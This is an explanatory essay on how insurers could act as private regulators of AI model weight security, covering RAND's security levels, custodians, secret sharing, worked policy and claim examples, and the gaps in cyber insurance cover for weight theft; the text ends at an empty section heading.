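# Insurers as private regulators of how AI model weights are kept

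## Model weights, their custodians and the basics of insurance

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that hold the weights of the most capable models have strong reasons to guard them and could in principle insure them against theft, as a bank insures the cash in its vault. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft has reasons to ask how well the buyer guards the file, to demand changes, and to charge more or refuse cover if the answers are poor. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance, since one private firm sets security rules for another by contract. How far it could work for model weights depends on what a thief gains from them, who holds them, who wants them, and how an insurance policy divides a loss.

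### Why a stolen copy cannot be called back

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that describe its network, until the network predicts its training data well. The final weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) starts from this point, and most later work on the subject uses its terms. It was published by RAND, a non-profit research institute with long ties to US national security work. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief may be able to infer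 the architecture from the weights.

Someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the developer's own file in place. The first sign of a theft may therefore be somebody else's use of the model, or there may be no sign at all. The developer can do little even once it knows. It has more control when outsiders gain access to a model without getting its weights, as happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use a model over the internet. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's latest account of its risks, the key gave them access to several models for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning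 about it, and nobody reached the weights. It could do so because the models were running on machines where it controlled access, whereas it could not have shut off a stolen copy.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

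A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Many of these are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they are not included in the weights file. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in how much the surrounding filters block. Anyone who copied the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

Two facts work in the owner's favour. A stolen copy becomes outdated, because the thief gets no later versions. The file for a leading model is also several terabytes, which gives defenders a large transfer to watch for. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists limits on outgoing bandwidth first among its notable controls. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send out at one gigabit per second, and more than eighteen days if the defender caps the connection at ten megabits per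 second.

### Who holds the weights

A custodian is any party that holds the weights or the keys that decrypt them. The developer is nearly always a custodian and usually owns the model as well. It constantly uses the weights to train and test the model and to serve customers, but RAND observed that most of this work does not require anyone to read the whole file. A developer can therefore put narrow, copy-resistant interfaces between its staff and the weights.

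Each cloud service that offers a model can add a custodian, depending on whose machines run the model and who controls the encryption keys. Anthropic's February report listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available from Anthropic directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. It also listed versions of Claude for national security customers on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Inference means running a trained model, and an inference partner runs another company's model for users on its own hardware. Its staff and software therefore work closer to the decrypted weights than those of a host that only rents out machines.

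A share custodian holds only one piece, or share, of a model's weights, produced by a cryptographic method called secret sharing. The method splits data so that a chosen number of shares, say three out of five, restores the original exactly, while any smaller number gives no information about it. A thief who breaks into one host therefore gets nothing useful without also getting enough shares from the others. Operators also cut weights into parts to spread a large model over many chips, but this gives no such protection, since each part is a readable portion of the weights. Running the model normally requires bringing the shares together again, because methods for computing directly on shares are still very slow for models of this size. Secret sharing therefore mainly protects stored copies and backups.

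The number of places that need guarding is growing. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in August that it expected weight security to get harder, partly because new computing capacity was coming from providers of uneven security maturity. In October, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of data centres to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, citing its own building programme.

### RAND's five security levels

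To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 ways to get at weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five classes of attacker, each able to do everything the class below it can, and used the experts' judgements to score how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each security level, SL1 to SL5, should defeat one class of attacker. A defence is added at the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1 on the attack it blocks.

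| Level | Attacker the custodian should be able to keep out |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The levels rest on expert judgement, which is firmer for the lower levels because RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states. RAND also warned that it may have underestimated the threat. The most advanced intrusions often go undiscovered for years, and national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The scale does not give the chance of a theft in a given year, which is the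 number an insurer would most like to have.

RAND's June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added to an appendix but did not change the levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, begins to spell out what the top level would require of an AI data centre. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets up a parallel five-level scale for the know-how behind models, which someone can pass to an outsider in a short conversation. Security conditions are easier to write for weights than for know-how, because weights can be kept in a few places and locked up.

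### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the rating, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well the two laboratories protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what would stop a state as capable as China.

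Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about precision, since much of what separates one level from the next can't be seen from outside, and a reviewer without access can miss good controls as easily as bad ones. But it does little to answer the larger point, because Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop states. According to rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report described the protections around its stronger models as meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. (Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is easily confused with RAND's SL3.) The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders and state attackers using zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard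 of protecting against them.

The February edition was more specific, excluding state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's standard excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. It then excluded sophisticated insiders generally, according to the update log of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). RAND puts disgruntled employees in its third class of attacker, so on paper ASL-3 is somewhat narrower than SL3, which fits the reported rating fairly well.

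Closing the gap is likely to slow the development of models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen's remedies are to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. In May Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the lost productivity and planned to run some inference in isolation in the near future. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027. A cyber policy usually runs for twelve months, so an insurer signing one now would be covering a custodian that, if Anthropic is right about both itself and its rivals, cannot reliably keep out a determined state.

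### One policy, from application to claim

Suppose an inference partner wants insurance against someone copying a developer's weights from its servers. It applies, usually through a broker, and answers questions about its security, past incidents and contracts. The insurer's underwriter then decides whether to take the risk, on what conditions and at what price. An applicant can show the underwriter information it withholds from the public. Anthropic's public report in August, for example, listed ten controls on weights and redacted the caveats on six of them. An underwriter might ask for the unredacted version, send in an auditor, or require two employees to approve every request to access the weights.

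The insurer offers a year's cover for a premium of $1.5 million. The limit, the most it will pay, is $50 million. The retention, the part of each loss that the buyer bears, is $1 million. It keeps small claims away from the insurer and gives the buyer a reason to be careful, since people tend to take less care over risks they have passed on.

The policy has two kinds of cover. First-party cover pays for the buyer's own losses, such as the cost of hiring investigators, the cost of rebuilding its systems and the income lost while they are down. Third-party cover pays what the buyer owes to others, as well as its legal defence costs. Which matters more depends on the custodian. Our inference partner does not own the weights, so its main exposure is a lawsuit from the developer. If the developer were the buyer, the lost value of its model would be a first-party loss, and it would be much harder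 to estimate. The policy also has exclusions, which are clauses naming losses the insurer will not pay for. Acts of war are a common exclusion, and because states are among the likeliest thieves, the wording of that clause could decide whether the cover is worth buying.

Few insurers would want to cover one customer for $50 million on their own, so this one buys its own insurance, called reinsurance. In return for a share of the premium, a group of reinsurers agrees to pay the part of any claim above $10 million.

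Eight months later a thief copies the weights. The inference partner notifies its insurer, which checks how the theft happened, whether the partner kept to the policy's conditions and whether an exclusion applies. Investigation and repairs cost $6 million, and the developer settles its lawsuit for $70 million, though the settlement does not recover the stolen copy. The total loss is $76 million. The inference partner bears the first $1 million as its retention. The insurer owes the next $50 million, of which it pays $10 million itself and collects $40 million from its reinsurers. The remaining $25 million is above the limit and falls on the inference partner, which therefore owes $26 million in all and may not have that much.

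The insurer needs the premiums from 34 such policies to fund this one payment, before covering its expenses. This works only if thefts are rare and the other 33 custodians do not lose their weights to the same attacker or software flaw. The questions are therefore whether insurers' conditions, prices and audits can make custodians safer than they would otherwise be, and whether insurers and reinsurers can bear the remaining risk.

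## When insurance makes the insured more careful

Economists usually expect insurance to make people less careful about the losses it covers, an effect they call moral hazard. Some legal scholars argue that insurers can more than offset this effect, so that their customers take more care than they would uninsured. This claim is known as the regulation thesis.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can make the insured more careful. An insurer has to collect information about risk to set premiums, and the same information shows which precautions are worth paying for. Once it has collected the premium, it also saves money when a customer avoids a loss. And an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can win customers from its rivals by requiring it and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs. In a shorter version of the article for the Cato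 Institute, they compare a premium that varies with risk to a tax on expected harm, paid in advance. A regulator must decide whether to require a safety measure, whereas an insurer only has to work out how much the measure cuts expected losses, and each customer can then compare the discount with the cost. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not think that insurers always do better than government, since insurers' incentives sometimes differ from society's.

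The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the sceptics' case in 2022, arguing that most of what insurers do to change their customers' behaviour only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. For example, a custodian whose policy has a $1 million retention must pay the first $1 million of any loss. It will be more careful than one with full cover, but no more careful than one with no insurance, which would also have to pay that first $1 million.

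### Trout's model

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout tries to work out when this happens, using a five-step model. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and stands to gain if policymakers accept his conclusions, though other organisations funded the research.

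1. Imagine rational, well-informed firms, and courts that make each firm pay for all the harm it causes. Such a firm adds precautions until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. This is the ideal level of care.
2. Real firms usually fall short of it. Some could not pay the damages they might owe, some expect a government rescue, some are racing competitors, and some are simply too optimistic.
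3. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, and the higher the policy's limit, the stronger the effect can be.
4. The insurer pushes care back up with prices, conditions, inspections and other tools.
5. If the rise in the fourth step is larger than the fall in the third, insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that it has reduced harm overall.

Insurance makes a firm more careful when the insurer's tools add more care than moral hazard takes away. Abraham and Schwarcz in effect doubt that this happens often. Trout adds that the result depends heavily on how careful the firm was before it had insurance. If its care were already ideal, an insurer could only do harm, so the case for regulation by insurance is strongest where firms are furthest from ideal care. He presents his model as a diagram and puts no numbers on it.

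He expects the largest gains where accidents are rare and very large and the victims are not the firm's customers. Customers can take their business elsewhere, which gives a firm some reason to be careful even without insurance. The pollution studies he cites fit this view. Insurance against small, frequent pollution appears to have sometimes made it worse, whereas cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. The theft of weights from an inference partner can harm both customers and outsiders. The developer is the partner's customer and can inspect it or leave, but people whom a thief later harms with the model can do neither.

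### What an insurer can do

Insurers already use all of the following tools in other kinds of insurance.

| Tool | How it raises care | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | The buyer bears the first part of each loss | The deductible on a car policy |
| Risk-based premium | Safer buyers pay less | Car insurers often take 20% off for an anti-theft transmitter |
| Monitoring | The insurer checks the buyer's care during the policy | Insurers' engineers inspect nuclear power plants |
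| Conditions | The buyer must take certain precautions to get cover | Cyber insurers require a second proof of identity at login |
| Refusal | The insurer turns the buyer away | In most US states, a driver whom every insurer refuses cannot legally drive |
| Claims investigation | The insurer can reject a claim if the buyer lied or broke the terms | Insurers recheck application answers after a claim and may cancel the policy |
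| Safety research | Insurers pay to find better precautions | US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars |

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff also count insurers' dealings with public regulators among these tools, as when car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory. A retention, the part of a loss the customer bears, works even if the insurer knows nothing about the customer. Most of the other tools require the insurer to know what the customer is doing.

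### A control that costs $4 million

In a hypothetical example, an inference partner has $300 million in assets and a 2% chance each year of losing the weights it holds. A theft would cause $2 billion of harm, for which the partner would be fully liable. A security control costing $4 million a year would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $20 million a year. But the partner cannot lose more than its $300 million, so it would save only $3 million a year by adopting the control and chooses not to.

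Such a firm is judgment-proof. It could not pay the full damages it might owe, so it takes too little care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay on AI liability, applies this point to very large harms. Once the damages have bankrupted a company and used up its insurance, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Suppose the partner must carry a $500 million policy and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, which is $10 million without the control and $5 million with it. The control costs less than the $5 million discount, so the partner buys it. If the insurer cannot tell whether the control is in place, it charges $10 million either way and the partner skips the control. The table shows the partner's total expected costs in millions of dollars a year. Because the harm is far above the policy's limit, the partner's own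 $300 million is at risk in every row.

| Situation | Control | Premium | Expected loss of own assets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance, no control | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| No insurance, control | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Insurer sees security, no control | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Insurer sees security, control | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Insurer cannot see security, no control | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
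| Insurer cannot see security, control | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |

An insurer with imperfect information can still change the partner's decision. The control already saves the partner $3 million of its own money, so any discount above $1 million, a fifth of the full discount, is enough.

The table shows no moral hazard because the partner would lose everything in a theft with or without the policy. Moral hazard does appear when the policy covers the whole loss. Suppose a firm has $600 million in assets and a theft would cost it $500 million. Without insurance, the firm buys the control because it saves $5 million a year in expected losses. With a $500 million policy at a flat premium, the control saves the firm nothing, so the firm drops it and the chance of a theft doubles.

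The partner may also stand to lose more than $300 million. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, point out that bankruptcy costs a firm's owners its future profits as well as its present assets. If those profits were worth more than $100 million, the partner would buy the control without insurance. But in the same model, firms that are mainly at risk of ordinary commercial failure take even less care than a judgment-proof firm would.

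Judgment-proofness is mostly a problem of smaller custodians. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that several start-ups probably could not. The leading developers have grown a great deal since then. For the largest firms, Trout puts more weight on other distortions, such as the race for market share. A developer in that race may skimp on isolating its systems because isolation slows its researchers, even if it could easily pay for the damage from a theft.

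### Whether the insurer can see the care

The best evidence that observation matters comes from car insurance. Ben-Shahar (2023) reviews research on insurers that track how their customers drive and set premiums accordingly, and reports a fall of roughly 30% in fatal accidents. Some of this difference could arise because careful drivers are more willing to accept a tracker, but a study that Trout cites found the drivers who signed up were safer to begin with and then became 30% safer still.

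Security is much harder to observe than driving. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires, which miss how a customer has actually set up its encryption or logins. Insurers therefore base most premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security often gets no discount (the bottom row of the table). Brokers and customers also resist closer inspection, and an insurer that insists on it may lose business to one that does not. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as hard for AI.

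Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, sometimes with the help of cloud providers. Scanning is less useful for weights than for most cyber risks. A scan can find an unpatched server, but it can't easily establish that two people really review each request to read the weights, so an insurer would need auditors on site. Auditors are more affordable here than in most cyber insurance because there are few custodians and the policies would be large. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million already get disproportionate attention.

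Trout also argues that crude premiums do some good, because even a premium based only on a company's size rises as the company does more of the risky activity. For weights, an insurer could charge by the number of sites that hold a decrypted copy, which is far easier to check than how good the security is at each one. This would give a custodian a reason to keep fewer copies, but not to guard each copy better.

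### Whether anyone would buy the policy

In the example, the partner's cheapest option is to have neither insurance nor the control, which costs it $6 million a year, while having both costs $12 million. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so somebody has to make it buy the policy. Trout cites a study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes in this situation.

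The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) dispute that insurance alone will make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Insurance probably will not work without liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has no claims for an insurer to price.

Contracts can compel firms to insure, as statutes can. Trout notes that AI developers can hardly do business with large corporate customers unless they carry cyber and general liability policies. A weight owner could refuse to hand its model to an inference partner that lacks adequate cover. This requirement would apply to the small custodians, which are the most likely to be unable to pay damages, but not to the owner itself. A large owner with a legal duty to insure could meet it through a captive, an insurer it owns, unless the law ruled that out. A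 captive has little independence from its parent, so it is unlikely to demand much.

### Whether rivals take the benefit

Suppose the insurer spends a one-time $12 million to install a control that halves the customer's expected claims from $10 million a year to $5 million. If the premium stays the same, the insurer gains $5 million a year, so the customer must stay for three years for the insurer to recover its spending. In the second year, however, a rival that has spent nothing can offer the same policy for $6 million. Abraham and Schwarcz identify this as a main reason why competing insurers invest little in their customers' safety. The customer might also decide that it is now safe enough to go without insurance, unless the law requires it to insure.

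Insurers that have overcome the problem have usually operated in concentrated markets. Trout cites research suggesting that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. He also points to American Nuclear Insurers, a specialised company that has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover for US nuclear plants and sends its own engineers to inspect them.

Several companies may hold the same model weights, which adds a further complication. Trout notes that a firm that improves its security can make others more attractive targets. If half the thieves that the $4 million control keeps out then steal the same weights from another host, the control is worth $10 million a year to society instead of $20 million. That still justifies the cost, but the partner's insurer would overstate the benefit unless it also covered the other host. An insurer that covered every company holding a model would have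 a reason to improve security at the weakest one first.

### When the policy attracts the criminal

Insurance can also change the behaviour of people who are not party to it, an effect called third-party moral hazard. In the usual example, kidnappers who think a traveller's insurer will pay see the traveller as a better target and can hold out for a larger ransom. Trout mentions some anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance reduced kidnapping. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019), a draft by Gideon Parchomovsky and Peter Siegelman, explains that deductibles and required precautions are poor remedies because they act on the insured, while much of the trouble here comes from the criminal.

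Kidnap insurers have nevertheless found a way to manage it. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) reports that all such insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where competing insurers use standard contracts, follow one procedure for resolving kidnaps and exchange information to keep ransoms stable. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* adds that Lloyd's can exclude a member that breaks the common procedure and imposes costs on the others. In a summary for SIOE, a society of institutional economists, Shortland reports that there are about 20 insurers and that 97.5% of victims come home alive. That figure is good evidence that the insurers handle kidnaps well, but it does not show how many kidnaps would happen if nobody had insurance.

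A custodian's insurance doesn't help a thief who wants to run the stolen model, and most of the worry about states is that they want the model for themselves. An extortionist who threatens to publish the weights can benefit, because insurance increases what the victim can pay. The closer comparison is ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data or threaten to leak it. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, compares it with kidnapping and notes that some people regard generous ransom payments by insurers as a major cause of ransomware. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further, arguing that insurers profit from hacking because it increases demand for their policies. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately keep risks high.

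Paying a ransom makes less sense for stolen weights than for hostages. Kidnappers who release a hostage have nothing left to sell, but a thief who has been paid can keep a copy of the weights, so the insurer would be paying only for a promise not to use or sell them. The insurer therefore has good reason to exclude extortion payments, and to do so publicly, so that the policy doesn't give anyone a motive to steal.

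### Why negligence rules favour lawyers

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, which can be much less than the harm the customer caused. Under a negligence rule, a custodian owes damages only if it took less care than the law required. Its insurer can therefore save money by preventing thefts or by making negligence harder to prove, and paying lawyers sometimes costs less than improving security. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

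Schwarcz and Wolff describe cyber insurers that bring in lawyers soon after an attack to keep the investigation's findings out of any later lawsuit. Trout reports that these lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. If this happened after a theft of model weights, the custodian might never learn exactly how the thief got in. Its insurer would also have a poorer record of which safeguards had failed, and so less to go on when it set conditions for the next customer.

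Negligence liability can also keep the standard of care from rising. Courts tend to judge a firm's care against common practice in its industry. An insurer that covers most of an industry will want every customer to reach that standard, but it has little reason to pay for research that would raise it. If SL3 on RAND's scale became the norm for custodians, a custodian that met it might not be negligent when a state stole its weights. In that case, its insurer would owe nothing and would gain little by pressing for SL4.

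Under strict liability the custodian pays however careful it was, so its insurer saves money mainly by reducing thefts. Trout cites workers' compensation, which made US employers liable for injuries at work regardless of fault from the 1910s. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also changing, so it is uncertain how much of that fall was due to insurers. A weight owner can create a similar rule through a contract that makes its inference partner pay for any theft from the partner's servers. People whom the thief later harms have no such contract, so their claims would depend on the general law.

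Sceptics and supporters both favour mandatory incident reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff would put it ahead of stricter liability, and Trout wants both. He reports that laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches made it harder for them and their insurers to hide damaging facts, and that they then put more effort into reducing harm.

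## What a policy against weight theft would have to cover

An insurer has a reason to improve a custodian's security only if it would pay for the losses that poor security causes. Existing policies cover fewer of those losses than a custodian might expect. One theft of weights can cause four kinds of loss, and insurers deal with each in a separate clause or policy.

### Four losses from one theft

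After a theft, the custodian has to find out what happened and repair the systems the thief got into. The owner loses part of the commercial value of its model. A host or inference partner may owe the owner money under their contract. The thief may use the model to harm other people, for example by breaking into their computers, and the victims may sue whoever lost the weights.

Four lines of insurance might cover the theft of model weights. Cyber insurance covers break-ins and data breaches, and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a supplier whose service fails a customer. Crime insurance covers theft, including by employees, and general liability insurance covers injury to people and damage to property.

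| Loss | Line most likely to pay | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation and response | Cyber | No payment for improving security beyond its earlier level |
| Lost value of the weights | None | Cyber insurers exclude the value of trade secrets |
| Custodian's debt to the owner | Cyber or technology E&O | Limits on sums that the custodian owes only because of the contract |
| Harm to strangers | General liability, perhaps cyber | Cyber insurers exclude physical harm, and general liability insurers resist claims about data |

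Insurers have often argued that general liability, crime and E&O policies do not cover data breaches, according to the law firm Proskauer. Crime policies mainly cover money, securities and physical property, and cyber insurers such as Beazley (2021) exclude the theft of those things. Weights are none of them, so a cyber policy is the natural place to look for cover. Custodians do buy such policies. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, lists cyber insurance in its March 2026 annual report alongside retained forensic experts and regular penetration tests, according to Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

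### What two cyber insurers would pay

A specimen policy from Chubb (2019) and the definitions in Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* show roughly what cyber insurers promise, though later editions and individual contracts may differ.

Both insurers would pay for lawyers and forensic investigators on reasonable suspicion of a breach. This suits weights, because a custodian may never have more than a suspicion that they were stolen. Both would also reimburse a ransom paid to a thief who threatened to publish the weights, though Beazley would do so only if it had agreed in writing beforehand. An insurer covering weight theft has more reason to exclude this ransom than any other payment.

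Neither insurer covers what the weights are worth to the developer that owns them. Chubb will pay to restore data, but the developer still has its own copy, so there is nothing to restore. Chubb also excludes the data's market value and the cost of the research that produced it, and it names trade secrets in both exclusions. Beazley excludes profits, royalties and lost market share. Business interruption cover doesn't help much either, because it requires an interruption, and a developer whose weights have leaked can go on selling access as before. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) repeats a list by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, that includes the theft of trade secrets among the risks cyber policies may cover. An insurer can cover the response to such a theft without covering the secret's value, so a developer that relied on this list could be disappointed.

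A company that hosts someone else's weights is better covered than one that holds its own. Chubb's policy covers confidential information that belongs to third parties, and Beazley's counts the theft of a third party's trade secrets from the insured's custody as a data breach, so in principle both would cover a developer's lawsuit against its host. But the largest item, the market value of the weights, could be disputed under Chubb's policy. It excludes claims for the market value of trade secrets in a passage that is mainly about first-party cover but also uses the language of liability cover, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to such a lawsuit.

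The contract between host and developer can weaken this cover. Neither insurer pays liquidated damages, a sum that the parties fix in advance, beyond what the host would have owed without the contract. If the $70 million that the inference partner owed the developer were a fixed sum, and a court would otherwise have awarded $40 million, the insurer would count only that $40 million and the partner's $6 million of costs. It would pay $45 million after the $1 million retention, and the partner's own share of the $76 million loss would rise from $26 million to $31 million. A host that had taken every reasonable precaution might owe nothing without the contract, and then the whole fixed sum would be uninsured. This is awkward, because contracts of that kind also give the insurer the best reason to prevent thefts. A developer could avoid the problem by claiming its actual loss instead of a fixed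 sum. Chubb generally excludes liability that exists only under a contract, but makes an exception for protected information stolen through a failure of network security.

Some customers also ask a supplier to add them to its policy as an additional insured. This could hurt a developer under Beazley's definitions, because a customer's information would no longer count as third-party information once the policy insured that customer.

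Insurance is least likely to pay for harm the thief does to strangers. Chubb's cyber policy excludes bodily injury and property damage, so at most it would cover financial losses, such as money lost to a fraud committed with the stolen model. General liability policies cover injury and damage, but insurers may argue that a data leak is not the kind of accident they insure, and some now exclude generative AI altogether. Beazley treats related claims as a single claim made on the date of the first one, so if people sued a custodian over one stolen model for ten years, all their claims would share one year's coverage limit.

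### Whether any AI policy names the theft of a model

Insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older lines and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairings, three people independently judged from public material whether the insurer openly covered the threat, excluded it, was silent about it or had no visible position. Silence means that an older policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes a loss involving AI, so the outcome would depend on contested wording.

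They found open cover in 243 pairings (17%), silence in 127 and exclusion in 91. The other 969 had no public position. They acknowledge that the 17% is an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered whenever an insurer's marketing named it. They did not test what insurers would pay on a claim.

The AI insurers in Leung and colleagues' survey have visibly focused on hallucination (confident false answers), model drift (a decline in accuracy over time), bias, intellectual property claims, failures of AI agents and deepfakes, but not on theft of the model itself. Several products have much broader wording, and Leung and colleagues judged that AIUC's covers 44 of the 55 threats. But terms such as "AI agent failure" describe harm that an AI system does to others, so a custodian would be unwise to assume that they cover somebody copying the system.

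### Why a copied file is hard to insure

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, as they would with a stolen car. The insurer has no missing object as evidence and has to rely on records of who read the file and what data left the developer's systems, which a capable attacker will try to alter. Weights also lack the kind of price guide that settles most arguments about a car's value.

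A theft of weights may also go undiscovered for years. Insurers already face such delays with other cyber incidents. According to the insurance trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2021), this is why the standard US cyber form pays under the policy in force when the customer discovers the incident. In an example from PropertyCasualty360 (2018), a dismissed employee broke into a company's systems in April 2016 and the company noticed in June 2017, so the 2017 policy would pay.

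The amount of the loss is harder to settle, because honest experts could value the same theft at the full cost of training or at close to zero. An owner could claim the cost of training the model or the sales it lost because of the theft. If a state ran the model in secret for its own purposes, the owner might lose no sales, whereas a thief who published the file could sharply reduce the model's price within days. The model would also have lost value as newer ones replaced it, even without a theft.

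Harm done later with a stolen model is even harder to trace to its source. If criminals used one to break into a hospital, the hospital would have to show that they used this model, that they ran a stolen copy instead of paying for access, and which of several hosts lost it. An owner can give each host a slightly altered copy so that a leaked file can be traced, but this only helps if somebody finds the file. Poor records also make a host harder to sue, so its liability insurer may not press for better ones.

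### Whose dishonesty an insurer will cover

Insurance is for losses that happen by chance. If a company could collect after deliberately handing over its customers' weights, it could sell them to a rival, report a theft and be paid twice. Courts commonly refuse to enforce cover for a policyholder's own deliberate wrongdoing, and insurers exclude it anyway. Theft by an employee acting for himself is more like a burglary, because the company doesn't want it to happen and can only make it less likely.

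The difficulty is deciding whose acts count as the company's. Chubb excludes criminal and intentional acts by an insured, and it treats the conduct of the company's top officers, including the chief executive, the general counsel and the chief information security officer, as the company's own, except when an officer acts outside that role as what it calls a "Rogue Actor". Ordinary staff are not on the list, so the exclusion should not remove the host's cover when an administrator steals weights for his own profit. Chubb also pays for the company's defence until a final finding or an admission of wrongdoing, after which the company must repay the money.

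Beazley's definition of unauthorised disclosure has a similar effect, because it excludes anything a member of senior management knew about, consented to or acquiesced in. If a host's directors quietly obeyed a government order to hand over a developer's weights, the host would probably have no cover.

Secret sharing makes this exclusion more important, because it leaves collusion among hosts as one of the main remaining threats. Suppose a developer splits its weights among three hosts so that any two pieces restore the file, and the managers of two hosts combine theirs. Both hosts' insurers can refuse to pay. This serves the exclusion's purpose of keeping the colluding hosts' own money at risk, but the developer can recover only what the two companies own.

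The developer could instead buy first-party cover against dishonest hosts, much as employers buy cover against dishonest staff. An insurer could sell this cover because the collusion is a matter of chance from the developer's point of view. After paying a claim, the insurer could sue the hosts in the developer's place, a right called subrogation, so the hosts would still be liable for the loss. If a junior employee at each host had combined the pieces without their managers' knowledge, the hosts' own policies could also cover the loss.

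### Cover for cryptocurrency keys and trade secrets

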